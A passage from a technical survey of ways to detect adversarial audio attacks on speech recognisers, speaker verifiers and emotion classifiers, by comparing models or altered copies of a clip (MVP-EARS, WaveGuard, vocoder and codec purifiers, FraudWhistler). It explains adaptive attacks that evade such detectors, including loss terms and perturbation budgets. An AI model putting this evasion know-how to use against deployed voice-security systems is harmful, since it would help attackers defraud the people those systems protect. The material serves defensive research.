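No one had a reliable way to make transferable audio attacks in 2019, but Zeng and colleagues expected that to change and wanted to train the detector in advance. They could do so without any audio, because the classifier takes only similarity scores as input.

If an attack fools both the protected model and Google's recogniser, both output the attacker's command, and their transcripts agree as closely as they would on an ordinary recording of it. To simulate such an attack, the team drew the Google score at random from the scores of ordinary clips, and drew the other two from the scores of real attacks. An invented example of the resulting three scores is 0.45 for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, 0.97 for Google and 0.41 for Amazon.

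The team simulated six kinds of attack, with 2,400 examples of each. All six kinds fooled the protected model. Three of them also fooled one checking model, and the other three also fooled two. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 96.46% to 99.25% when it was trained and tested on the same kind of attack.

The classifier did much worse at detecting a kind of attack missing from its training data. Each row of the table shows a classifier trained on one kind of attack, and the last three columns show its detection rate for attacks that fool two checking models.

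| Checking models fooled in the training attacks | DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Google fooled | DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Amazon fooled | Google and Amazon fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the real attacks) | 36.79% | 30.33% | 65.17% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 89.12% | 75.75% | 63.33% |
| Google | 68.13% | 16.04% | 82.58% |
| Amazon | 20.75% | 58.50% | 86.21% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Google | – | 76.17% | 74.38% |
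| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Amazon | 23.13% | – | 72.12% |
| Google and Amazon | 10.08% | 16.04% | – |

The first row is the most worrying, because it describes the detector that was 99.88% accurate on real attacks. In each of these simulated attacks, one checking model still gives a transcript quite unlike the protected model's, yet the detector misses a third to two thirds of them. All three scores were usually low together in the real attacks, so the classifier did not learn to treat a single low score as suspicious, and two high scores could outweigh it.

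The last row has a similar explanation. When attacks fool Google and Amazon, only the DeepSpeech 0.1.1 score is low, so a classifier trained on those attacks comes to depend on that score. Attacks that fool DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Google instead leave only the Amazon score low, and the classifier detects just 10% of them.

A classifier trained on attacks that fool two checking models generally also detected attacks that fool only one of the two, at rates close to 100%. The team therefore trained a final version on all three kinds of two-model attack together. It reached 97.22% accuracy on those kinds, missing 2.08% of attacks. It also caught all the real attacks and all the simulated ones that fooled a single checking model.

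However, its false alarm rate was 3.47%, compared with 0.04% for the classifier trained on real attacks. If one command in 100,000 is an attack, a rate of 3.47% produces about 3,500 false alarms for every attack. The increase is hard to avoid, because a detector must treat every lone disagreement as a possible attack if it is to catch attacks on which only one checking model disagrees. On ordinary speech, one of three recognisers will fairly often make a mistake that the others don't.

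A defender could get much the same behaviour without simulated attacks by setting a threshold on the lowest of the three scores. Training may find a slightly better boundary, but the defender still has to trade missed attacks against false alarms.

### What a simulation without audio can show

The simulation tests the last step of the detector. It shows that a classifier can learn to flag an attack when one of three checking models disagrees, but that a classifier trained only on today's attacks may not. Anyone who trains a classifier on several similarity scores should check for this problem.

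The simulation can't show how often a real attack would leave at least one checking model unfooled, because the team designed all six kinds of simulated attack to do so. The team left out attacks that fool all four recognisers because it considered them difficult or impossible to make for the foreseeable future. Simulating them would have been pointless anyway, because all three scores would come from the pool for ordinary speech. The detector would therefore flag these attacks about as often as it flags ordinary speech, which is 3.47% of the time for the final version.

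The individual scores may also be unrealistic. The team drew each score separately, so a simulated attack either fools a checking model completely or affects it no more than an ordinary attack would. A real attack strong enough to fool Google's recogniser might partly fool Amazon's, which could then output part of the command and get a middling score. Such attacks would be harder to separate from ordinary speech. The team also drew the training and test sets from the same pools of scores, which made the test easier. For the final version, the team represented ordinary speech with 7,200 lists of scores but had only 2,400 ordinary clips, so the two sets probably shared some clips as well.

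### Later tests and criticism

Zong, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, object that MVP-EARS relies on attacks not transferring between recognisers, and that running several recognisers may be impractical. Their detector uses a single model, as does *WaveGuard* (2021), which compares one recogniser's transcripts of the original clip and an altered copy. Much of the later work on detection has also avoided running a second recogniser.

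The only later test of MVP-EARS on new attacks appears to be in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024). The paper used real audio designed to fool many recognisers at once, and it targeted commercial services from Microsoft Azure, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. The detector used two, three or four recognisers, and all ten commands evaded it in every combination. Zeng and colleagues had left this case out of their simulation about five years earlier.

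The result is damaging, but it doesn't measure how many clips the detector catches. The paper's main tests count a command as successful if at least one adversarial example works, so a detector could stop many of the clips and still score zero. One success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but an attacker who has to succeed the first time might do worse. The paper also describes a simplified detector that flags a clip when the transcripts differ, and it doesn't report false alarms. Adding MVP-EARS's phonetic encoding and similarity scores probably wouldn't help, though, since they make the comparison more lenient.

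No detector published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare transcripts from current recognisers, and nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment with them. The 99.88% figure therefore applies to protecting an old DeepSpeech release against attacks from 2018.

Rebuilding the detector with current models would take more than swapping the recognisers. Phonetic encoders such as Metaphone work on letters, so the system would first have to convert digits to words. Metaphone's rules are also specific to English spelling, so they would not help with the Urdu clips that Mansoor and colleagues' recognisers transcribed in different scripts.

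Transfer tests suggest which current pairs are worth trying. The untargeted attacks in *Hearing the Unspoken* left the small Whisper's error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. If such an attack ruined a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser's transcript, a small Whisper would still produce nearly the true sentence, and the two transcripts would clearly differ. HuBERT would be a less reliable check on wav2vec 2.0, because attacks on one carried over to the other to some extent.

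*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested transfer in the opposite direction, from the small Whisper to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Most existing attacks again transferred poorly. The paper's new attack, which alters features of the speech and then resynthesises the audio, caused consistently more errors in both receiving models. People who transcribed the altered clips had an error rate of 5.47%, so the words were still clear to listeners.

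An attack that causes high error rates in two recognisers might still be caught by comparing their transcripts. The recognisers can get the same sentence wrong in different ways, and the detector would flag the difference. Testing this would require comparing the two wrong transcripts with each other, but transfer studies normally compare each one only with the correct text.

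## Transfer and detection in single-label voice classifiers

Single-label classifiers lack the long outputs that help keep attacks from transferring between speech recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues found that 99% of targeted attacks transferred between the single-label copies of their small digit recogniser, so comparing the labels of two copies would catch about 1% of them.

Copies of the team's original recogniser, which outputs letters, disagreed on 8% of ordinary clips. If the single-label copies disagreed about as often, such a detector would flag ordinary clips at about eight times the rate it flagged attacks, so an alarm would be evidence that the clip was harmless.

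However, the 99% is close to a worst case. Abdullah and colleagues designed the experiment to keep eleven factors that earlier research had found to limit transfer, including differences in architecture and model complexity, from interfering. A defender would instead look for a checking model that differs from the protected model in as many of these ways as possible. How much this helps varies by task.

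### Speaker recognition

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, measured transfer between ten speaker recognition systems. At each step, their score-based attack, FakeBob, makes 50 noisy copies of the clip, looks at how the noise changes the score, and estimates the gradient from that. For a verifier that accepts a clip x when its score S(x) reaches a threshold θ, the attack minimises:

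**max(θ − S(x), −m)**

The loss stops falling once the score exceeds the threshold by the margin m. With a margin of zero, the attack can stop as soon as the verifier accepts the clip. A larger margin makes the clip more likely to fool other systems. In one test between two similar systems, the transfer rate rose with the margin, reaching 100%.

The ten systems were of three types. A GMM (Gaussian mixture model) describes a voice as a blend of bell-shaped clusters of sound features and scores how well a recording fits them. An i-vector system starts from a similar model of average speech and uses a few hundred numbers to summarise how a recording differs from it. An x-vector system uses a neural network to produce its list of numbers.

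The table shows targeted transfer rates. In open-set identification, the classifier chooses one of five enrolled speakers or "none of these", while in closed-set identification it always chooses one of the five.

| Source model | Receiving model | Open-set identification | Closed-set identification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector | i-vector, one setting changed | 100% | 88–100% | 100% |
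| i-vector | i-vector, five settings changed | 72.5% | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| i-vector | i-vector, different training data | 67.5% | 93.3% | 67.5% |
| i-vector | x-vector | 40.0% | 25.3% | 38.3% |
| i-vector | GMM | 5.0% | 30.7% | 5.0% |
| GMM | i-vector | 62.0% | 76.9% | 57.9% |
| GMM | x-vector | 34.0% | 28.2% | 33.3% |

If the protected model is the i-vector system and the task is open-set identification, a checking model that differs in one setting, such as frame length, would catch no attacks. An x-vector system would catch 60% of attacks and a GMM 95%.

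In closed-set identification, the GMM misidentified the speaker in 88% of the attacks crafted against the i-vector system, but classified only 31% as the attacker's chosen speaker. Comparing the two systems' outputs would catch the other 69%.

The GMM's 95% depends on the attacker using the i-vector system as the source. An attacker with access to a GMM could compute the attack on that instead, and 62% of the resulting clips would also fool the i-vector system. For those clips, both systems would output the attacker's chosen speaker, so the detector would catch none of the attacks that succeeded. A checking model therefore needs to differ from the model it checks and also be hard to attack or hard for the attacker to obtain.

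The GMM would also cause many false alarms on audio played aloud in a room. When Chen and colleagues played genuine speakers' recordings through a loudspeaker one metre from a phone, the i-vector verifier accepted all of them but the GMM verifier rejected 62%, so a detector comparing their decisions would have flagged that 62%. When they submitted the same recordings as files, the GMM verifier rejected 5% and the i-vector verifier 1%.

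The perturbations in these transfer tests were loud, with signal-to-noise ratios of roughly 6 to 10 dB. At 8 dB the perturbation has about a sixth of the recording's power. Loud perturbations are easier to notice or filter. FakeBob could fool its source model at about 31 dB, but the tests don't show how often such quiet attacks would transfer. Attacks computed on a GMM fooled Microsoft's commercial identification service 26% of the time, but its verification service refused 190 of 200 clips as too noisy and accepted only one.

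Most verifiers today use neural networks, for which there is less evidence. When Deng and colleagues attacked a HuBERT speaker model, its similarity scores differed clearly from those of two other networks, and a detector could find that difference. However, the attacks only stopped a voice from matching its own speaker, which is easier than making it match a particular customer.

### Emotions, keywords and other sounds

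*STAA-Net* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) measured untargeted transfer between four emotion recognition models. Emo18 and Zhao19 are small networks with about a million weights each, while wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM are pretrained models with about 90 million each. The paper compared projected gradient descent, which computes a perturbation separately for each clip, with its own attack, which trains a network to produce perturbations. That network learns patterns that work on many clips, so its perturbations should depend less on the details of the source model.

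The table shows how often each attack changed a model's answer on DEMoS, a collection of Italian speech with seven emotions.

| Source model | Attack | Emo18 | Zhao19 | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emo18 | Projected gradient descent | 67.8% | 52.7% | 27.7% | 12.6% |
| Emo18 | STAA-Net | 78.5% | 53.6% | 41.3% | 28.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Projected gradient descent | 74.2% | 65.1% | 99.1% | 33.6% |
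| wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 78.1% | 82.4% | 76.1% | 52.1% |

These rates imply a minimum detection rate. Suppose WavLM is used to check wav2vec 2.0, and both models gave the same label before the attack. Of the gradient-descent attacks that fooled wav2vec 2.0, at most 34% also fooled WavLM (33.6 out of 99.1), so comparing labels would catch at least 66%. For STAA-Net, the same calculation gives at least 32%. With Zhao19 as the checking model, there is no guaranteed minimum, because STAA-Net fooled Zhao19 more often than it fooled wav2vec 2.0.

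The detector would do better than the minimum whenever the two models gave different wrong labels. *Enhancing Transferability of Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Lifelong Learning*, by Ren, Han and colleagues, gives an example in which an altered clip of angry speech fooled three networks. One labeled it "guilt", with a probability of only 0.38, and the other two labeled it "sadness", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97. Comparing the first network with either of the others would expose the attack, but comparing the other two with each other would not.

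False alarms are a bigger obstacle for emotion models. On DEMoS, wav2vec 2.0 is 91% accurate and Zhao19 72%, so they must disagree on at least 19% of ordinary clips. On IEMOCAP, a collection of English speech with four emotions, even the two large models are only about 67% accurate. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, they would disagree on about half of ordinary clips.

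Keyword models are much more accurate, but attacks transfer between them fairly well. Comparing labels might catch as few as 41% to 44% of Deng and colleagues' shuffling attacks, given the transfer rates in their tests.

A checking model that takes a different kind of input may do better. *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* (Tian, Long and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers that take the raw waveform with classifiers that take a spectrogram, which shows how the strength of each frequency changes over time. The sounds were street noises and ships, not voices, and the attacks were untargeted.

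An attack on a waveform model succeeded 96.0% of the time on that model but only 19.0% on a spectrogram model. An attack on the spectrogram model succeeded 88.6% of the time on that model and 23.7% on the waveform model. Comparing the two models' labels would catch at least 80% of the successful attacks in the first case and 73% in the second. Tian and colleagues suggest that the attacks transfer poorly because converting audio to a spectrogram changes the distribution of the data and the two kinds of model have different architectures.

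They also present an attack that transfers better between waveform and spectrogram models. It combines the outputs of one model of each kind and backpropagates the gradient through the spectrogram calculation to the original sound. The waveform model would dominate a simple average, so the attack adjusts how much each model's output counts at every step. The basic version fooled its two source models 96.6% and 89.8% of the time. Against models it had not used, the average success rate was about 37% for waveform models and 39% for spectrogram models. An attacker who knows only that the defender uses one model of each kind would therefore succeed much less often than one who has both models.

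The most useful result for a defender is that the attack rarely fooled two models trained on adversarial examples, even though they had the same ResNet-18 design as the source models. It fooled them 7% and 6% of the time, compared with 63% and 69% for two larger ResNet-50 models with ordinary training, so training mattered more than architecture in this test. But the attacker wasn't trying to fool the adversarially trained models, and the test used only clips that every model classified correctly, so it gives no false alarm rate.

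### Pairing a weak model with a strong one

Two verifiers that are both wrong about a recording always agree, because each can only accept or reject it. The same is true of two models that classify speech as real or synthetic, and Wu and colleagues report that such models are also vulnerable to transferable attacks. Comparing the models' scores gives the detector more information than comparing only their decisions.

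Peng, Li and Lee (2021), in *Pairing Weak with Strong*, use disagreement between two models to detect attacks on speaker verification. One of these "twin models" is fragile and the other is relatively robust. As Wu and colleagues describe the design, attackers can access the fragile model but not the robust one. The two models give similar scores to an unaltered recording. An attack raises the fragile model's score, but the robust model's score doesn't rise to match, and the detector looks for this inconsistency.

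Pairing a robust model with a fragile one makes sense when robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary speech, because the defender can still use the fragile model for everyday decisions. If the robust model were just as accurate, the defender could use it alone.

The two models' scores have to be on the same scale before they can be compared. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one acceptance threshold was 1.45 for the i-vector system and 0.091 for the GMM, so subtracting one raw score from the other would be meaningless. A common remedy is to subtract each model's average score on ordinary recordings and divide by the standard deviation.

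In this invented example, both models' scores are on a common scale, and each model accepts a speaker at 0.50 or above. The defender takes 1,000 unaltered recordings and calculates the difference between the two scores, |s₁ − s₂|, for each. For 990 of them the difference is at most 0.18, so flagging anything larger gives a false alarm rate of 1%. The recordings should include other people's voices as well as the customer's, because an attacker will usually start from someone else's voice.

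| Clip | Protected model | Checking model | Difference | Scores differ too much? | Decisions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, clear recording | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.04 | No | No |
| Customer with a cold | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 | No | Yes |
| Attack that doesn't transfer | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.59 | Yes | Yes |
| Attack that partly transfers | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.31 | Yes | No |
| Attack that only just succeeds | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.14 | No | Yes |
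| Attack that fully transfers | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 | No | No |

Comparing scores avoids a false alarm for the customer with a cold and catches an attack that both models accept, but it misses the attack that only just succeeds. If the protected model's score is 0.50, a score of 0.32 from the checking model is enough to keep the difference within the limit. The defender could also require both models to accept, but that would turn away the customer with a cold.

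Like the thresholds that Zeng and colleagues set using only ordinary clips, this threshold requires no examples of attacks. It therefore avoids a problem that Wu and colleagues describe, in which a detector trained on known attacks missed those made by other methods.

Comparing scores may also make FakeBob's use of a larger margin less useful. A larger margin helps an attack transfer, but it also raises the protected model's score. Unless the checking model's score rises almost as much, the difference between the scores grows and the detector is more likely to flag the clip.

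The design relies heavily on keeping the robust model secret. An attacker with a copy could design audio to fool it too. An attacker without a copy could still learn about the model by submitting many clips and seeing which ones the system blocks. The FakeBob attack needed about 2,500 queries on average to fool a commercial verifier, so an attacker who is allowed that many attempts can learn a lot.

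### Comparing all the probabilities

A classifier with several labels gives a probability for each, and a detector can use all of them. The mismatch detector that Monteiro and colleagues tested on images passes all the probabilities from two models to a third classifier. With two keyword spotters that each recognize the same ten words, the third classifier would receive 20 numbers per clip. It could flag a clip that both spotters label "stop" if one gives the word a probability of 0.99 and the other only 0.40.

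The method should suit any voice model that chooses a label from a fixed list, including emotion and speaker identification models. But its good results on images may not hold for voice models if attacks transfer between them with high confidence, because both models would then give a high probability to the same wrong label.

### Training models to disagree

A defender who picks two existing models has to hope that they react differently to attacks. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, instead trained five image classifiers together to label ordinary images correctly while disagreeing on images with random noise added. The training minimises:

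**average error on ordinary images + λ × average agreement on noisy images**

The constant λ sets how much weight the training gives to disagreement. To measure the agreement between two classifiers, the training multiplies their probabilities for each label and adds the products. If there are two labels and both classifiers give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the second classifier reverses the two probabilities, the agreement is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

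Each of the five classifiers ranks all the labels for an image, giving 0 to the most likely, 1 to the next and so on. The detector adds up the five ranks for each label and takes the lowest total as its measure of disagreement. A label that all five classifiers put first has a total of 0, and a label that three put first and two put third has a total of 4. The detector flags an image when the lowest total exceeds a threshold, which was 2 for handwritten digits and 5 for small colour photographs.

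| Input | Digits flagged | Photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Images with harmless random noise | 30.4% | 39.2% |
| Basic iterative attack | 99.7% | 48.8% |
| DeepFool attack | 45.0% | 42.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner's image attack | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| The same attack, by someone unaware of the detector | 3.4% | 6.4% |

The first three attacks are white-box attacks on the ensemble's classification and aren't designed to avoid detection. Surprisingly, the attacker in the last row knew less but got past the detector more often. This did little harm on digits, where the ensemble still labelled 82% of the altered images correctly. On photographs it labelled only 48% correctly and flagged 6%. Training the classifiers to disagree on random noise evidently didn't make them disagree on these attacks.

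An attacker can also aim directly for agreement between the models. When Bagnall and colleagues added the agreement term to the basic iterative attack on photographs, the detection rate fell from 48.8% to 27.1%. But the attack also became less damaging, with the ensemble labelling 26% of the images correctly instead of 8%.

A detector that flagged a third of clips with slight random noise would be impractical for voice systems, which have to work in kitchens, cars and busy streets. Training on a different kind of perturbation might help, but the classifiers would have to tell it apart from everyday noise.

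### Choosing diverse models with kappa

A defender with several candidate models needs some way to measure how differently they behave. The simple agreement rate can mislead when one answer is very common. If two keyword spotters each answered "no keyword" at random 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of clips (0.9² + 0.1²) without detecting anything. The kappa statistic corrects for such chance agreement:

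**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict. Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying, for each label, the share of clips that one model gives that label by the share that the other model does, then adding up the products.

In the invented example below, two emotion models each label the same 100 clips.

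| First model's label | Second: anger | Second: sadness | Second: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Sadness | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| Neutral | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

The models agree on 20 + 15 + 20 = 55 clips. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.33, so kappa is (0.55 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.33.

Two spotters can have a low kappa on ordinary audio because they are inaccurate. If they choose among ten equally common words and use each word equally often, their kappa is at least 0.89 when both are 95% accurate, but about 0.31 when both are only 60% accurate and err independently. A defender who selected spotters by lowest kappa alone would choose the less accurate ones and get many false alarms.

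In *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, Wei and Liu (2020) avoid this by choosing image classifiers in two steps. They first keep only models about as accurate as the protected model on ordinary inputs. They then choose teams of these models with a low average kappa on "negative examples", roughly the inputs that models get wrong. The chosen models therefore agree when they are right and differ when they fail.

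The evidence that kappa helps in choosing a team of models is fairly weak. In *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested the approach on ten image attacks against a single protected model, using 100 images. The best low-kappa team corrected or flagged an average of 95% of attacks, compared with 92.5% for a team drawn at random from the same pool and 90% for another low-kappa team.

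Kappa also can't show whether attacks transfer better in one direction than the other, because it is the same whichever model comes first. In open-set identification, only 5% of attacks on the i-vector system fooled the GMM, while 62% of attacks on the GMM fooled the i-vector system. Kappa can help narrow a long list of candidates, but the defender should then compute attacks on each model and measure how often the other gives the same wrong answer.

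### Adding a text check to speaker recognition

Many speaker models are text-independent, meaning that they judge the voice whatever the person says. Abdullah and colleagues propose putting a speech recogniser in front of the speaker model to check that the caller spoke the expected words. They think this would bring the protection of long outputs back into speaker recognition, because a transferred attack would fail at the recogniser and never reach the speaker model.

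This would work only if the attack had to change the words. For example, the attacker might alter a recording of the customer saying something else so that the recogniser transcribes it as the required phrase. Targeted attacks on recognisers transfer poorly, so this attack would probably fail unless the attacker had access to that recogniser.

But an attacker can say the required phrase and alter the recording so that the speaker model identifies the voice as the customer's. The recogniser would transcribe the words correctly and let the clip through. FakeBob works in much this way. Chen and colleagues tried to detect its clips with a method that looks for disturbed transcripts, but it did no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.47 and 0.51. They attribute this to FakeBob leaving the transcript unchanged.

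A text check can still make an attack harder if the system chooses a new phrase for every call, because the attacker has to compute the perturbation while the system waits. In open-set identification, FakeBob took an average of 38 minutes per clip against the i-vector system and about 4 minutes against the GMM, which is too slow for a phone call. A trained generator could be fast enough. The one in Chang and colleagues' work on emotion recognition takes about a hundredth of a second per clip, but nobody has shown that a generator this fast can imitate a chosen speaker well enough to pass a bank's verifier.

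## Comparing one model's answers to altered copies of the audio

A defender can also look for disagreement without a second model. The protected model, f, processes the clip x and an altered copy T(x), where T might add noise, filter the sound or compress it. The detector flags the clip if the answers are too far apart:

**difference between f(x) and f(T(x)) > threshold**

The method relies on adversarial perturbations being finely tuned. A small change to the audio often breaks them, while ordinary speech usually survives it.

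### A checking model made from the protected one

If g(x) = f(T(x)), then g takes in audio and gives an answer, just as a separate checking model does, so the earlier formulas still apply. For single-label classifiers, the detection rate for targeted attacks is 1 minus the share of those attacks that still produce the attacker's answer after the alteration.

However, g shares every weight with f. If T changes the audio very little, f and g give almost the same answers, so the detector raises few false alarms but misses most attacks. If T changes the audio drastically, it breaks nearly every attack but also most ordinary speech. The defender can choose a strength in between, which isn't possible with a ready-made second model. But an attacker who has f can build g from just a description of T.

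A two-sample recording shows how an attacker could use that knowledge. In this example, T replaces both samples with their average, and a speaker model's score rises by 3 for each unit added to the first sample and by 1 for each unit added to the second. An attacker who doesn't know about T follows the gradient and adds (3, 1), which raises the score by 10. Averaging turns this perturbation into (2, 2), which raises the copy's score by only 8, so the attack adds 2 to the gap between the scores. An attacker who knows about T can add (2.5, 2.5), which averaging leaves unchanged. Both scores then rise by 10 and the gap doesn't grow. This perturbation is only 12% larger than the first, or about 1 dB louder, whereas a good alteration would force a much larger increase.

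### Altered copies and transcripts

*WaveGuard* applies the method to speech recognisers. It counts the character edits between the two transcripts and divides by the length of the longer one. The paper tested five alterations:

- **Down-sampling** cuts 16,000 samples a second to 6,000 and fills the gaps by interpolation.
- **Quantisation** rounds each sample to one of 64 levels.
- **Filtering** weakens the lowest and highest frequencies.
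- **Mel inversion** reduces the sound to its energy in 80 mel bands and rebuilds a waveform from those energies.
- **Linear predictive coding** keeps a rough mathematical description of the speaker's vocal tract and regenerates the speech by passing random noise through it.

The attacks used 100 recordings from Common Voice. Detection accuracy was 95% to 100% on three kinds of targeted attack, including one designed to work despite room acoustics. On an untargeted attack, it was 83% to 92%, depending on the alteration. Untargeted attacks are harder to detect this way because they garble the original sentence instead of replacing it with a very different one.

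In one example, the robust attack made the recogniser output "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After quantisation, the transcript was "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment", a difference of only 6 characters in 43. The other four alterations changed most of the sentence.

Some attacks survive mild alterations even when the attacker makes no attempt to evade the detector. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), all the attack files against an audio-language model still worked after a 20% change in volume, and 70% still worked after noise reduction. None of the clips played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a phone's microphone worked after either treatment. Attacks in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also partly survived filtering, MP3 compression and resampling.

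### What it costs to fool both copies

*WaveGuard* also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the alteration exactly. The attacker adds a term to the usual loss, so that both the clip and its altered copy have to produce the target sentence t:

**size of d + c₁ · L(f(x + d), t) + c₂ · L(f(T(x + d)), t)**

Some alterations, such as rounding, have no useful gradient. For these, the attacker applies the alteration but calculates the gradient as if the alteration had left the audio unchanged.

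The table shows the perturbation needed to bring the detector's AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Loudness is measured at the perturbation's loudest point, relative to the loudest point of the recording.

| Alteration | Largest change to any sample | Loudness | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
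| Down-sampling | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| Linear predictive coding | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

Filtering barely hinders this attacker, who only has to make the perturbation about 1 dB louder to evade detection. Mel inversion forces the attacker to make it 30 dB louder, which makes it plainly audible. When the attacker could change each sample by at most 500, the detector with mel inversion still had an AUC of 0.97. Mel inversion probably works better because it discards much of the detail that people don't hear, so a perturbation has to change something audible to survive.

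An AUC as low as 0.11 means that the attacks looked more consistent than ordinary speech, because the attacker had optimised both transcripts to match.

### Partial transcripts and other alterations

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, transcribed the opening part of a clip by itself and compared the result with the same part of the full clip's transcript. This method detected Carlini and Wagner's attack with an AUC of about 0.93, and the adaptive attacks they tried failed. But *WaveGuard* reports that a later attack fooled the detector every time, with very little extra perturbation, by including several possible cutting points in its loss.

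Kwon and Yoon (2020), in *Acoustic-decoy*, detected 97% of attacks on a speech recogniser by comparing its answers before and after low-pass filtering the audio, rounding it to 8 bits or removing silences. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Adversarial Example Detection Using the Audio Style Transfer Learning Method*, used a network that changes a recording's style but keeps its content. This raised the target model's accuracy on adversarial examples from 2.1% to 79.2%, and its accuracy on the original clips was 81.4%.

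Despite the title, those figures measure how well the method repairs audio. If accuracy means the share of clips answered correctly, they also imply a minimum detection rate. The answer must have changed from wrong to right on at least 77% of the adversarial examples, and a comparison would flag that change. The false alarm rate can't be worked out this way.

### Re-synthesised speech and speaker verification

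A speaker verifier gives a similarity score, so the detector can compare the score s for the original clip with the score s′ for the copy. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*, Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021) made the copy with a neural vocoder, a network that generates a waveform from a spectrogram. They trained the vocoder on real speech, so its output tends to resemble real speech, without the perturbation. They set the threshold for |s − s′| using only genuine recordings.

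The vocoder was poor at repairing attacked audio. At one attack strength, the verifier's equal error rate was 91% without the vocoder and still 52% with it. But the vocoder changed the scores enough for the detector to catch 94.8% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. When the attacker could change each sample by only half as much, the detection rate fell to 81.6%, probably because quieter attacks raise the original score by less.

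*Scalable Ensemble-Based Detection Method Against Adversarial Attacks for Speaker Verification* (Wu, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) compares many such alterations, which it calls purifiers, and combines the best six. Three regenerate the speech with neural networks, and the other three add random noise at different levels. Each clip therefore has six score differences, one for each purifier. The detector fits a statistical model to the differences measured on genuine speech and flags any clip whose differences fit the model badly.

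In *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) then tested neural codecs in the same set-up. These codecs compress speech into a short series of codes and rebuild the sound from them. The table gives detection rates at two false alarm rates.

| Alteration | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, better of two settings | 67.4% | 14.4% |
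| Demucs, a speech denoiser | 44.8% | 19.1% |
| Parallel WaveGAN, a vocoder | 97.5% | 94.1% |
| Random noise at three levels | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| Ensemble of six purifiers | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| Descript codec | 99.3% | 98.3% |

Quantisation worked well on transcripts but does badly here, possibly because a targeted attack on a recogniser has to control a whole sentence, which is easier to disrupt than a single score.

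The ensemble caught 95.2% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 0.01%, compared with 86.3% for Parallel WaveGAN alone. If one attempt in 100,000 were an attack, there would be about ten false alarms for each real attack at that rate. But 0.01% of the 37,720 trials in this test set is fewer than four, so the threshold depends on only a few recordings.

The wrong codec can make the detector miss most attacks. The worst of the 15 that Chen and colleagues tried was a version of EnCodec that keeps very little data per second. In a test with somewhat weaker attacks, it caught only 32% of them at a 1% false alarm rate, because its reconstruction changed the scores of genuine speech too much.

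In *MDD*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how the strength of an alteration affects detection. Their detector hides patches of the spectrogram and fills them in with a diffusion model guided by a transcript. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 95.0% of attacks with nothing hidden, 96.9% with a tenth of the spectrogram hidden, and 76.3% with half hidden.

The newest comparison suggests the choice among good purifiers matters little. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, trained a network to add noise that disrupts attacks but preserves the speaker's identity. At 1% false alarms, comparing scores before and after this treatment caught 96.6% of attacks. Using plain random noise instead caught 94.6%, and all nine methods compared caught between 93% and 97%.

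### FraudWhistler

In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined several alterations that take little computation instead of looking for a single excellent one. They screened 15 and kept six: rounding, compression, white noise, echo, deleting short stretches of sound and deleting narrow bands of frequencies. Rounding and white noise each have two settings, so the speaker model processes eight altered copies as well as the original.

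The detector collects the eight score differences and adds summary figures, such as their mean and range. A one-class support vector machine then classifies each clip, using a boundary learned from ordinary clips alone. The team trained it on 700 ordinary clips. For each of three speaker recognition tasks, they tested it on 300 ordinary clips and 500 attacks generated with five methods.

In the headline accuracy of 98.7%, an attack counts as handled if the detector flags it or if the attack fails to fool the speaker model. The detector flagged between 86% and 94% of all attacks, and many of those it missed did not fool the speaker model. The third column below, calculated from the published results, covers only attacks that fooled the speaker model.

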